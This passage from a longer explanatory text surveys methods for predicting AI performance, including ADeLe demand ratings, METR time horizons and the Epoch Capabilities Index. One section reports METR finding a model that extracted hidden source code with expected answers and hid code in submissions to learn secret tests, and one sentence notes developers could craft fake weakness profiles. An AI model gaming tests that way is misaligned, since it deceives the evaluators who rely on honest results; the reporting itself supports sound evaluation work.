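The next step is to run a model on the rated items and plot, for each scale, how the model's success rate falls as the demand rises. Most items make more than one demand, so Zhou and colleagues use only items that are rated no higher on any other scale than on the one being plotted. For level 3 in natural science, for example, they keep items rated 3 for natural science and 3 or lower on every other scale. The model's ability on a scale is again the level at which it has a 50% chance of success.

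For Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, this procedure kept 3,785 of the 16,108 items for natural science. The model passed 62 per cent of them, and its estimated ability was 4.3. Adding 500 copies of each of the 699 hardest items would lower its average score to below 40 per cent, but its estimated ability would not change because its success rate at each level would stay the same.

An ability measured this way also doesn't depend on other models' results, because ADeLe takes difficulty from the written scales rather than pass rates. This is possible because each model can answer thousands of items, whereas a psychologist could hardly ask one person 16,000 questions.

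Selecting items by their highest demand doesn't completely isolate an ability. An item rated 4 for natural science may also be rated 4 for logical reasoning, and a model that fails it may lack either ability. If such combinations are common, a model that is weak at logical reasoning will appear to know less science than it does.

The curves are least reliable for the strongest models, which still pass many level 5 items. To make every curve fall eventually, the researchers added an imaginary result of zero success at level 20 and gave it half the total weight in the fit. Some models' estimated abilities are above 5, and those values depend heavily on that assumption. The 15 models in the main experiment range only from Babbage-002, which passed 10 per cent of the items, to OpenAI's o1, which passed 84 per cent, though Zhou and colleagues and Microsoft both also discuss newer systems.

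Zhou and colleagues also warn that a malicious developer could deliberately make an ability profile misleading by using the public scales to decide which items a model should fail, producing a believable pattern of weaknesses.

### How well the predictions hold

For ADeLe's main results, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate random forest to predict each language model's performance, rather than using these ability profiles. A random forest is a statistical model that averages many decision trees, each of which sorts items by whether particular ratings are above or below some threshold. Each forest takes an item's 18 demand ratings and its unguessability, and estimates the chance that the language model will pass the item.

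They compared the random forest based on demand ratings with two predictors that use the text of the question. One is a random forest given the average of numerical representations of the question's words. The other is a small language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, fine-tuned to predict passes and failures directly. Fine-tuning took about 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model studied, while training the demand-based random forest took four seconds on an ordinary computer.

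The researchers tested all three predictors on new items in three situations. In the easiest, the training data included other items from the same task. In the second, they left whole tasks out of training, and in the hardest, whole benchmarks. The table gives averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate models.

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen item the model passed received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen item it failed, so random guessing would score 0.50. Calibration error, in brackets, is the average gap in percentage points between predicted and actual success rates.

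| What the predictor uses | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.839 (1.1) | 0.810 (2.2) | 0.747 (3.7) |
| Average of the question's words | 0.805 (3.2) | 0.740 (4.7) | 0.480 (11.4) |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.840 (4.3) | 0.788 (7.5) | 0.692 (12.1) |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability only | 0.742 (0.6) | 0.701 (4.5) | 0.644 (8.9) |
| The other 16 ratings only | 0.827 (1.0) | 0.798 (2.2) | 0.731 (4.2) |

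On familiar tasks, predictions from the demand ratings rank items no better than the fine-tuned language model does, but their probabilities are more accurate. On new benchmarks, the wording of a question no longer helps predict whether a model will pass it, while the demand ratings still rank a passed item above a failed one about three times in four.

Good calibration alone doesn't help a user choose which items to trust the model on. If a model passes 84 per cent of the items in a familiar task and we predict an 84 per cent chance of success on each, the calibration error is zero, but we can't tell the easy items from the hard ones.

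A high AUROC can also mislead, because the tested items come from tasks of very different difficulty. Suppose a model passes 90 per cent of the items in one task and 30 per cent in another of the same size. A predictor that gives every item its task's pass rate would have an AUROC of 0.81, although it couldn't tell which items within a task the model would pass. Some of ADeLe's success on familiar tasks could come from such differences between tasks. The tutoring company that wants to know which algebra problems a model will fail needs an AUROC calculated on algebra problems alone.

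The averages also hide differences between models. For GPT-4o, AUROC falls only from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks. For o1, the most capable model in the study, it falls from 0.85 to 0.71, and the other reasoning models show similar losses. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard items and of benchmarks that cover enough combinations of demands. Both explanations are plausible, but the method still generalizes less well for the strongest models, which are the ones people most want predictions about.

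According to Microsoft's summary, ADeLe predicts how models such as GPT-4o will perform on new tasks with about 88 per cent accuracy. The preprint doesn't contain that accuracy figure. The closest match is GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88, which is for familiar tasks and doesn't mean that 88 per cent of the predictions were right. GPT-4o passed 71 per cent of the items, so always predicting a pass would be 71 per cent accurate.

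The summary also describes the method as comparing a model's ability profile with an item's demands. Zhou and colleagues did test a formula that does this without a trained predictor. It applies Rasch's formula to each of the 18 gaps between ability and demand, then averages the results with a score for guessing. The ordinary average gave an AUROC of 0.741, the geometric mean 0.738, and an average between the two 0.757. All three are well below the random forest's 0.839 on familiar tasks, so the ability profiles explain a model's results more simply but predict them less well.

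Those three figures are too close together to show whether abilities compensate for one another. With 18 abilities, even the geometric mean lets strengths outweigh a serious weakness. Suppose an item can't be guessed, and a model falls two levels short of it on one ability but has a 95 per cent chance on each of the other 17. If the guessing score doesn't lower the average, the formula gives the model about an 85 per cent chance of passing, while a non-compensatory rule would give it at most 12 per cent.

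Logistic regression, a simpler predictor, adds up the demand ratings with fixed weights for each language model, so a low demand on one scale can always offset a high demand on another. Its AUROC is 0.80 on familiar tasks and 0.71 on new benchmarks, about 0.04 below the random forest on both. The gap fits the idea that some shortages of ability can't be offset. But the random forest can also represent thresholds and curves on a single scale, which might account for the whole gap.

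### Familiarity, length and guessing

Three of ADeLe's measures have little to do with the abilities an item is supposed to test. Atypicality is meant to detect contamination. Volume accounts for items that are hard only because they combine many simple parts, as the ledger does. Unguessability accounts for multiple-choice questions being easier to guess.

These three measures alone produced an AUROC of 0.742 on familiar tasks. Their improvement over guessing was about 70 per cent of that achieved by all 19 ratings. A predictor can therefore do fairly well without information about the reasoning or knowledge an item requires. Zhou and colleagues conclude that many current benchmarks are hard or easy partly for reasons unrelated to what they claim to measure.

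But removing the three measures reduced AUROC by only 0.012 on familiar tasks and 0.016 on new benchmarks. Unusual and long items tend to demand more reasoning and knowledge, so either group of ratings can largely replace the other. The results don't show how much of a model's failure rate each group causes. Atypicality is GPT-4o's rating of how unusual an item looks, and nobody checked the items against the models' training data.

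The other scales overlap too. A predictor using only six of the 19 measures, including unguessability, logical reasoning and knowledge of formal sciences, had an AUROC of 0.811 on familiar tasks and 0.742 on new benchmarks, so most of the full set's predictive power comes from a few measures. The full set may still be worth keeping because it explains failures in more detail.

This overlap is a problem for the accountant. Her 300-line ledger is high in volume but demands little quantitative reasoning. If long items in the training data are usually also intellectually demanding, the data contains few items like hers. The predictor might predict failure because long items are usually hard, or success because items with simple arithmetic are usually easy. She could find out by adding some ledgers to the training data, but that would require testing the model on ledgers, which the predictor was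 meant to make unnecessary.

### Learning the demands from the text

ADeLe requires somebody to decide in advance which abilities matter. Shang, Tang and He (2026), in *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, let a statistical model find them. Their method starts with a numerical summary of each question's text. A neural network converts this summary into a short list of features, and each language model gets a matching list of capabilities. The formula is

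P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + u₁f₁ + u₂f₂ + …)))

where α is the language model's general success rate on that kind of question, expressed on the formula's scale, the f's are the question's features, and the u's are the language model's capabilities on those features.

A language model with capabilities (2, 0) and an α of 0 has an 88 per cent chance of correctly answering a question with features (1, −1), while one with capabilities (0, 2) and the same α has a 12 per cent chance. On a question with features (−1, 1), the chances are reversed. The formula is compensatory, because a good match on one feature can offset a bad match on another, but different questions can still be hard for different language models. The features have no names, so an evaluator who predicts a failure can't easily explain it.

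Shang and colleagues used 11 sets of questions, such as mathematics problems and factual recall, each with 436 to 29,407 questions. They trained the method on 80 per cent of the questions in a set and predicted results on the remaining 20 per cent. They also trained it on one set and tested it on questions from the others. They did not hold out any language models, so the training data included other answers from every model whose results they predicted.

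They tested whether the method could rank the language models on a given question and rank the questions for a given language model. Within a set, it did both well. It was consistently better at ranking language models than a version of Rasch's formula that estimates difficulty from the question's text. That version puts the language models in the same order on every question, so the improvement is evidence that their relative strengths depend on what the question is about.

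Across different sets, the method could often still rank the language models, which mostly requires knowing which ones are better overall. But when it ranked the questions for a single model, the scores were much closer to 0.50, the result of guessing. The accountant needs the second kind of prediction because she has one model and wants to know which tasks it will fail.

The results are weaker than they look because Shang and colleagues report the 90th percentile instead of the average. For each score, nine-tenths of the questions or language models did no better. Where the 90th percentile is near 0.50, the method was therefore close to useless, or worse, for almost all the language models.

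ADeLe did much better on new benchmarks, with an average of 0.747, but the comparison isn't fair because Zhou and colleagues trained on many benchmarks at once, while Shang and colleagues transferred from a single set of questions. A predictor trained only on mathematics can't learn which historical facts are obscure. Still, both studies found that similar wording is a poor guide outside the training material. ADeLe's word-based predictor also did no better than chance there. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* found a milder version of the same problem with AI agents on a benchmark left out of training.

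Shang and colleagues advise against using such predictions in place of direct tests on representative questions. A tutoring company with a large stock of similar problems could use the method to test fewer of them, but the method gives it little reason to skip testing when it starts teaching a new subject.

### When the new model is stronger than the old ones

ADeLe and the method of Shang and colleagues predict performance on new items for models that have already answered many others. Zhou and colleagues also trained one predictor for all 15 models, and its results were about the same. But it identified each model by a label, so it couldn't make predictions for a model it hadn't been trained on.

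Evaluators often want to predict a new model's score on a whole benchmark from its answers to a few items, using older models' results as a guide. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (2025) compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks. The methods were most accurate when the new model resembled the older ones, and their accuracy fell sharply when it scored higher than all of them. In that case, no existing method consistently beat a simple average of the new model's scores on a random sample of items. A method introduced in the paper did beat that average, but by a modest amount.

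Suppose, as an extreme case, that every older model fails the same 30 items in a benchmark of 100. Their results don't show which of the 30 are slightly too hard for them and which are far too hard. A new model might pass five of those items or 25, and a method that relies on the older results can't predict which. A random sample avoids this problem because it doesn't use the older models. With 50 items drawn from a large benchmark, the estimate for a model that passes 80 per cent would typically be off by about six percentage points, however weak its predecessors were.

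This also limits the savings from adaptive testing. The ten well-chosen items that recovered total scores on some safety benchmarks were informative about the models in that study. All ten might be too easy for a much more capable model, and the test would then show only that it is better than the others.

Later work makes more use of existing results. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) compares models using numerical summaries of their responses, even when the models have answered different questions. It includes a proof that this method needs no more new answers than methods limited to shared questions. The method helps when results are scattered, but a larger collection of answers from weaker models still may not show what a stronger model can do.

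*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) estimates how far to trust each predicted score, partly from how much several predictors disagree. If they disagree widely, an evaluator could run the benchmark after all. Agreement is less reassuring for an unusually strong model, because predictors fitted to the same weaker models could all be wrong in the same direction.

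## Extrapolating past the hardest tested tasks

A forecaster predicting whether a model could do a month-long task has to extend a curve fitted to shorter tasks, and the prediction depends heavily on which curve she chooses.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known curve of this kind is from METR. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, at which an AI model has a given chance of success, usually 50 or 80 per cent.

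METR's current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For tasks without a successful attempt, the time is an estimate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that these times probably overstate how long an expert who already knows the project would need, because the professionals start without any background.

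Each AI model attempts each task several times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR then fits this formula to each model's results:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the AI model's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is an item response model in which ln t is the difficulty and ln h is the ability, but METR fixes the difficulties in advance from human times, and the slope varies by AI model instead of by item. The formula assumes that longer tasks are harder for every AI model, so all models share the same order of difficulty (invariant item ordering). The curves of two AI models can still cross, so one model may have the longer 50% horizon and the shorter 80% horizon.

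The length at which a model succeeds with probability p is

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80%, the bracketed term equals 1/4. A model with a slope of 1 therefore has an 80% horizon a quarter as long as its 50% horizon. If the slope is 2, the 80% horizon is half as long as the 50% horizon.

A model with a 50 per cent success rate on tasks of a given length may pass some of them every time and fail others every time. GPT-5 had a 50 per cent time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

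The horizon also isn't the time an AI model spends working, since AI agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people. METR counts only tasks that nobody could easily split into independent parts, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks. By that rule, the accountant's ledger is a short task, because several people could each add up a page.

### One model at 64 hours

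METR estimated the 50% horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and its 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes. If the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, the 80% horizon is 0.194 times as long, which implies a slope of about 0.845. The curve then gives a 95% chance of success only on tasks of about 29 minutes or less. At 64 hours, four times the 50% horizon, the odds of success are 4^(−0.845), or 0.31 to 1, a chance of about 24%.

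Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve. He assumed that an AI agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, measured in human time. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay. For a model with a 16-hour horizon, a 64-hour task is four half-lives long, so the model would complete it about 6% of the time (1 in 16).

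A Weibull curve, borrowed from the statistics of survival times, is more flexible because its parameter k lets the failure rate change as a task goes on. The rate is constant when k = 1, as in Ord's proposal, and falls when k is below 1. The table compares the three curves. All of them pass through 50 per cent at 16 hours. The Weibull and logistic curves also pass through 80 per cent at 3 hours 6 minutes, which gives the Weibull a k of 0.69.

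| Human time for the task | Constant failure rate | Weibull | METR's logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 98% | 94% | 95% |
| 3 hours 6 minutes | 87% | 80% | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 64 hours | 6% | 16% | 24% |
| 160 hours (about a month's work) | 0.1% | 3% | 13% |

Below 16 hours, the curves differ by at most about 8 percentage points. At 160 hours, the logistic prediction is more than a hundred times the constant-rate one. METR's suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so its results can't rule out any of the figures in the last two rows.

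The two horizons that determine the logistic curve are uncertain too. If Mythos Preview's 50% horizon were really 32 hours and its 80% horizon were unchanged, its chance of completing a 64-hour task would be 40%, but its 95% horizon would shrink to less than 14 minutes. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the 80% horizon as 4 hours. With a 50% horizon of 16 hours, that would make the chance of completing a 64-hour task 20% and the 95% horizon about 50 minutes.

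### Which curve fits better

Ord no longer assumes a constant failure rate. His *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) describes an analysis in which Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. A Weibull curve always fits at least as well as a constant rate, which is the special case where its shape parameter, k, equals 1. Ord changed his mind because k was significantly below 1 for every AI model. The values clustered around 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for people. AI agents therefore do better on long tasks than a constant rate implies, and worse on short ones.

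Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Cognitive Dark Matter* by dividing each model's 80% horizon by its 50% horizon. A constant failure rate gives a ratio of about 0.32. They found ratios of about 0.3 for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, about 0.2 for leading models from GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, and 0.04 for people. Between GPT-4 and Mythos Preview, the 50% horizon grew 240-fold, from 4 minutes to 16 hours, while the curve of success rate against task length kept the same shape.

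The ratio of the 80% to the 50% time horizon is weaker evidence against a constant failure rate than it looks. METR calculates both horizons from the same logistic curve, so the ratio only restates that curve's slope. Errors in the human completion times also flatten the slope and lower the ratio, even if the true failure rate is constant. When a March study by METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizons without such errors, the ratio rose from about 0.10 to 0.17. This correction is very uncertain, but 0.17 is still well below the 0.32 expected under a constant failure rate, so errors in the human times are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

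Differences between tasks could have the same effect, because the data come from separate tasks of different lengths rather than from following an agent through one long task. Suppose a model completes one kind of 16-hour task 25 per cent of the time and another kind 75 per cent of the time, with a constant failure rate for each kind. If the two kinds are equally common, its average at 16 hours is 50 per cent. At 64 hours, its chances are 0.25⁴ and 0.75⁴, or 0.4 and 32 per cent, which average 16 per cent. This matches the Weibull prediction in the table, although the failure rate never falls during any task. The average would be a poor forecast for either kind of task. Near its horizon, GPT-5 always passed some tasks and always failed others, which suggests that such differences are large.

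Success rates on real research tasks also fall more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate implies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded at 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. If the longer tasks take twice as long on average, a constant failure rate predicts 0.46², or 21 per cent, for the longer group. In March the estimates were 23 and 13 per cent, and the same calculation predicts 5 per cent for the longer group. But the two groups may contain different mixes of work. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs and only 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that serve models, so averaging over different kinds of task could also explain the pattern.

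Choosing between the Weibull and the logistic is harder. Hamilton found that the logistic curve fits slightly better. The March study compared several curves by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. A logistic curve with the same slope for every AI model did best, but most of the others, including the Weibull and METR's usual curve, did about as well. Apart from the choice of units, that best curve is Rasch's formula with difficulties fixed by human time. Estimating a separate slope for each AI model apparently adds more noise than information. However, the tasks left out were no longer than those in the rest of the suite, so the comparison only tests predictions within that range of task lengths. The curve that did best could still be wrong at 64 hours.

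The curves also give different estimates for very short tasks. In Hamilton's fits, the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as the logistic's. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data, but he concludes that nobody knows which is right. METR does not report 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

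### How easy tasks change the 50% horizon

The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. If a model fails a few of them, the fit can account for those failures only by making the whole curve shallower. For a strong model, there are few long tasks to keep the other end of the curve low, so the shallower curve crosses 50 per cent at a longer task length.

METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results are strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than 2 hours. A model that stopped failing trivial tasks could therefore appear to get worse at long ones.

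Until March 2026, METR's fitting procedure mistakenly included a penalty that made all the curves too shallow. Removing it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20 per cent. Fitting other reasonable curves would lower those horizons by up to a further 35 per cent and raise the same models' 80% horizons by up to 100 per cent.

Failures on longer tasks can lower a model's estimated horizon. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, but METR estimated its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. The model had passed no tasks lasting two to four hours, and those failures lowered the curve at shorter lengths.

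The choice of tasks may affect a model's estimated horizon more than the choice of curve. When METR left out the tasks it has made public, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons changed by 5 to 10 per cent. The difference came almost entirely from a handful of machine-learning research problems at which Opus 4.6 was much better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these problems, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 may be very good at problems where the goal is to optimise a score. If so, its estimated horizon depends on how many of the longest tasks are problems of this kind.

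The human times are also noisy. The March study estimates that 80 per cent of individual timings are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and that 80 per cent of researchers' estimates are within a factor of 4. The tasks recorded as longest are especially likely to have times that are too high, because an overestimate can place a task among the longest. Counting every task above 8 hours as an 8-hour task lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10 to 15 per cent. The study's attempt to remove all the noise suggests that Opus 4.6's 50% horizon should be 25 to 40 per cent lower, but the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60 per cent.

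### The end of the task suite

In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks of 8 hours or longer from 14 to 31, but only 5 of its 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer. If those five were a random sample of such tasks and a model passed three, its true success rate could be anywhere from 15 to 95 per cent. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

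Longer tasks would not have settled the next case, because the AI model cheated. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. On others, it hid code in its early submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. METR calculated the model's 50% horizon in three ways. The last column below shows our forecaster's 64-hour prediction if GPT-5.6 Sol has the same slope as Mythos Preview.

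| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | Chance at 64 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 19% |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 52% |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Over 77% |

An attempt that ends in cheating doesn't show whether the model could have done the task honestly. Counting it as a failure probably underestimates the model's ability, and counting it as a success probably overestimates it. Discarding such attempts left METR with no results on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

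METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based partly on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Using the trend this way is sensible, but because the judgement partly relies on the trend, a forecaster can't count it as new evidence that the trend has continued.

By September, METR was testing capability in other ways, such as assessing Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly (METR, 2026). A few hard tasks can show whether a model does well on them, but they are too few to fit a curve.

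METR published new measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing *The Information*, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

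If these second-hand accounts are right, predicting performance on 40-hour tasks no longer requires extrapolating past the longest tested task, though predicting it on 160-hour tasks may. But estimated task times are less reliable than measured ones. If the new estimates are as noisy as the old ones, a task listed at 40 hours could easily take 10 hours or 160, so a forecaster would not know exactly where to place it on the time scale.

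### Predicting the next models

Forecasters also make predictions about models that don't exist yet, by plotting the 50% horizons of successive models against their release dates and extending the line. METR originally found that horizons doubled about every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January update, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Faisal reports the same doubling time from the November update.

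The two kinds of extrapolation give different answers about a 160-hour task. The table above gives Mythos Preview a 13 per cent chance of success at most. A later model could reach a 160-hour horizon in about a year at the recent pace of growth, or nearly two years at the original pace, since Mythos Preview's 16 hours would have to double 3.3 times. Both answers could be correct because they concern different models. The first depends on the shape of a curve across task lengths, and the second on how long the growth continues. If an existing model fails a month-long task, its successor a year later may still succeed, but rapid growth is no reason to trust the existing model with that task.

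The trend is less sensitive to measurement error than any single horizon. If every horizon were half as long as METR reports, each forecast date would be one doubling time later, but the growth rate would stay the same. Errors that affect only the strongest models change the growth rate slightly. GPT-4's horizon was 4 minutes in March 2023 and Opus 4.6's was about 12 hours in February 2026, which implies a doubling every 4.7 months. Replacing the 12 hours with the March study's noise-corrected estimate of 7 hours 38 minutes gives a doubling every 5.1 months.

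Forecasts of high reliability are much less certain. METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at about the same rate as the 50% and 80% horizons, because the trends for those two are very similar. But the two curves give estimates of the 99% horizon that differ by a factor of 20, which equals 4.3 doublings, or 16 months of growth at the recent pace. A company that needs an AI model to succeed 99 times in 100 could therefore make a large forecasting error even if it had the growth rate exactly right.

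Some forecasters estimate a new model's horizon without running METR's tasks. Naam gives a rule of thumb that each five-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models, corresponds to a doubling of the 80% horizon. Benjamin Todd, founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, used a similar index from Anthropic to estimate that the most capable models can complete tasks 30 to 40 hours long. This approach avoids the need for long tasks, which are scarce, but assumes that the relationship between score and horizon in models METR could measure also holds for models it can't. Naam also argues that such projections greatly overstate what AI models achieve in real research, which is a different kind of work from the tested tasks.

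Nobody can tell from the trend alone when it will end. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR rejects an S-shaped curve, which would level off, because growth has shown no sign of slowing. But an S-shaped curve looks exponential until it starts to bend, and METR notes that small changes in the data would put its plateau at very different heights. The lack of a bend so far is therefore weak evidence against one in the next few years.

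Forecasts of a slowdown need a reason beyond the past trend. *METR Time Horizons* attributes much of the recent gain to developers spending more on reinforcement learning, which they can't keep increasing as quickly once it makes up a sizeable share of their computing budgets. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. The November update reportedly found that growth was still exponential. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research.

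A forecaster can check the trend whenever a new model appears, as long as the suite still has tasks hard enough to measure that model. METR (2026) acknowledged in February that it would have to build much longer tasks, because most of the tasks used in its original calculation took people 8 hours or less. Timing one skilled person on a 160-hour task takes about a month of their work, and at the recent pace of growth, horizons would lengthen by about a fifth in that time.

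## Extending results to other benchmarks and to work outside them

A forecaster who estimates a time horizon from a general capability score assumes that results on many tests reflect one or a few underlying abilities, and that the same abilities will determine results elsewhere. A buyer who uses such a score to choose a model for work that no benchmark covers makes the same assumptions.

### One scale for many benchmarks

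The Epoch Capabilities Index puts models and whole benchmarks on a single scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives the equation behind it:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. This is the 2PL formula with a benchmark in place of an item and a percentage score in place of a pass. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The slope is shallow when a benchmark's items vary widely in difficulty, because scores then rise gradually as capability increases.

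The researchers had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. Old models have rarely been tested on new benchmarks, so the method compares old and new models through other models that were tested on both old and new benchmarks.

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 73% | Not tested |
| Middle model | 88% | 27% |
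| New model | Not tested | 50% |

If we set the easy benchmark's difficulty at 0, the old model's capability is 1 and the middle model's is 2. The middle model scored 27 per cent on the hard benchmark, so its capability is one unit below that benchmark's difficulty, which must be 3. The new model scored 50 per cent on the hard benchmark, so its capability is also 3. The equation predicts that the new model would score 95 per cent on the easy benchmark and the old model 12 per cent on the hard one.

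The comparison between the old and new models depends entirely on the middle model. Suppose its developer had trained it on problems like those in the hard benchmark, and without that training it would have scored 12 per cent there. Then the hard benchmark's difficulty and the new model's capability should both be 4. The researchers reduced this risk by dropping models with three or fewer scores. But if every developer trains for the same popular benchmarks, adding more models won't remove the bias.

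The paper fixes the zero point and units of its scale by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense language understanding, to 0 and its slope to 1. The published index uses a different scale. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on it and GPT-5 scores 150.

The equation fits most benchmarks that have more than 25 scores, and the average R² across all such benchmarks is 0.71. However, those scores helped set the equation's parameters, so the fit does not test the equation on new benchmarks. Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repairs, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models do better than predicted on GeoBench. Epoch AI itself calls a single number for capability over-simplified.

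The researchers also checked the scale against METR's time horizons. They used about 60 per cent of the models with known horizons to fit a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon, and kept the rest for validation. The R² was 0.85, compared with 0.75 for GPQA Diamond alone and a median of 0.62 across the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. SWE-bench Verified predicted horizons worse than guessing the average, which is surprising because METR's tasks are mostly about software.

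The resulting formula is

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

It gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 4 minutes, which matches METR's figure, and GPT-5 a horizon of about 3 hours, somewhat more than METR's 2 hours 17 minutes. Doubling the horizon takes 0.19 units of capability, or roughly five points on the published index, which agrees with Naam's rule of thumb.

This is a weaker test than the R² suggests. Newer models tend to have both higher index scores and longer horizons, so the two would correlate strongly overall even if they were barely correlated among models of the same age. A buyer choosing between two models released in the same month needs to know whether the one with the higher score also has the longer horizon.

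### What a dominant ability might be

Statisticians use factor analysis to look for a few hidden variables, called factors, that could produce the correlations between test scores. When models that do well on one test tend to do well on all of them, a single factor accounts for most of the variation the tests share. That factor may mainly reflect the models' size rather than general ability.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, examined 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. One factor accounted for 72 per cent of the shared variation, and model size explained nearly half of the differences between models on that factor. Controlling for size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48.

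Kearns therefore proposed a "structured capabilities" model, in which size affects several abilities, which in turn affect scores. Scores rise with ability along an S-shaped curve that starts at the score expected from guessing, and the model allows for errors specific to each task. The largest factor's share fell to 41 per cent, and the next two had 36 and 14 per cent.

Kearns presents this as removing a dominant factor that stood in for size. However, a version with the S-shaped curve but no allowance for size gave almost the same shares (41, 37 and 14 per cent), so the curve apparently broke up the dominant factor, rather than the allowance for size. The three new factors also still correlate with size.

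To test predictions, Kearns left out each of the 19 tasks in turn and estimated the models' abilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the lowest 80 per cent of scores on the omitted task to estimate how that task depended on those abilities, and predicted the top 20 per cent. The main comparison was with observational scaling laws, a method that summarises scores without allowing for errors specific to each task. The prediction errors below are on a transformed scale, so only their relative sizes matter.

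| Predictor | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.156 |
| Observational scaling laws | 1.473 |
| Model size alone | 3.561 |

The structured model did better than its main rival on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). If the two methods were equally good, the structured model would still do better on 12 or more tasks about 18 per cent of the time. Both methods had less than half the error of predictions based on size alone, so the factors can't just be stand-ins for size. But all 19 tasks were multiple-choice and came from one collection, and predicting one of them from the others is much easier than predicting an unrelated benchmark.

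Developers seldom publish the size of leading models, so Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used release dates instead. The study covers 12 benchmarks and 96 configurations of recent models, where a configuration is a model at a particular reasoning setting. The first of three factors accounted for 74.5 per cent of the shared variation, and release date accounted for half of the differences between configurations on that factor. Removing the effect of date lowered the factor's share by 14.9 percentage points, just below the 15-point threshold Zhu had set in advance.

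Bigger and newer models may really be better at almost everything, so a factor that follows size or date can be real. Such a factor is enough to predict that GPT-5 will beat GPT-4 on a new test. It helps much less in choosing between two models of the same size and age, because their differences come mostly from other sources.

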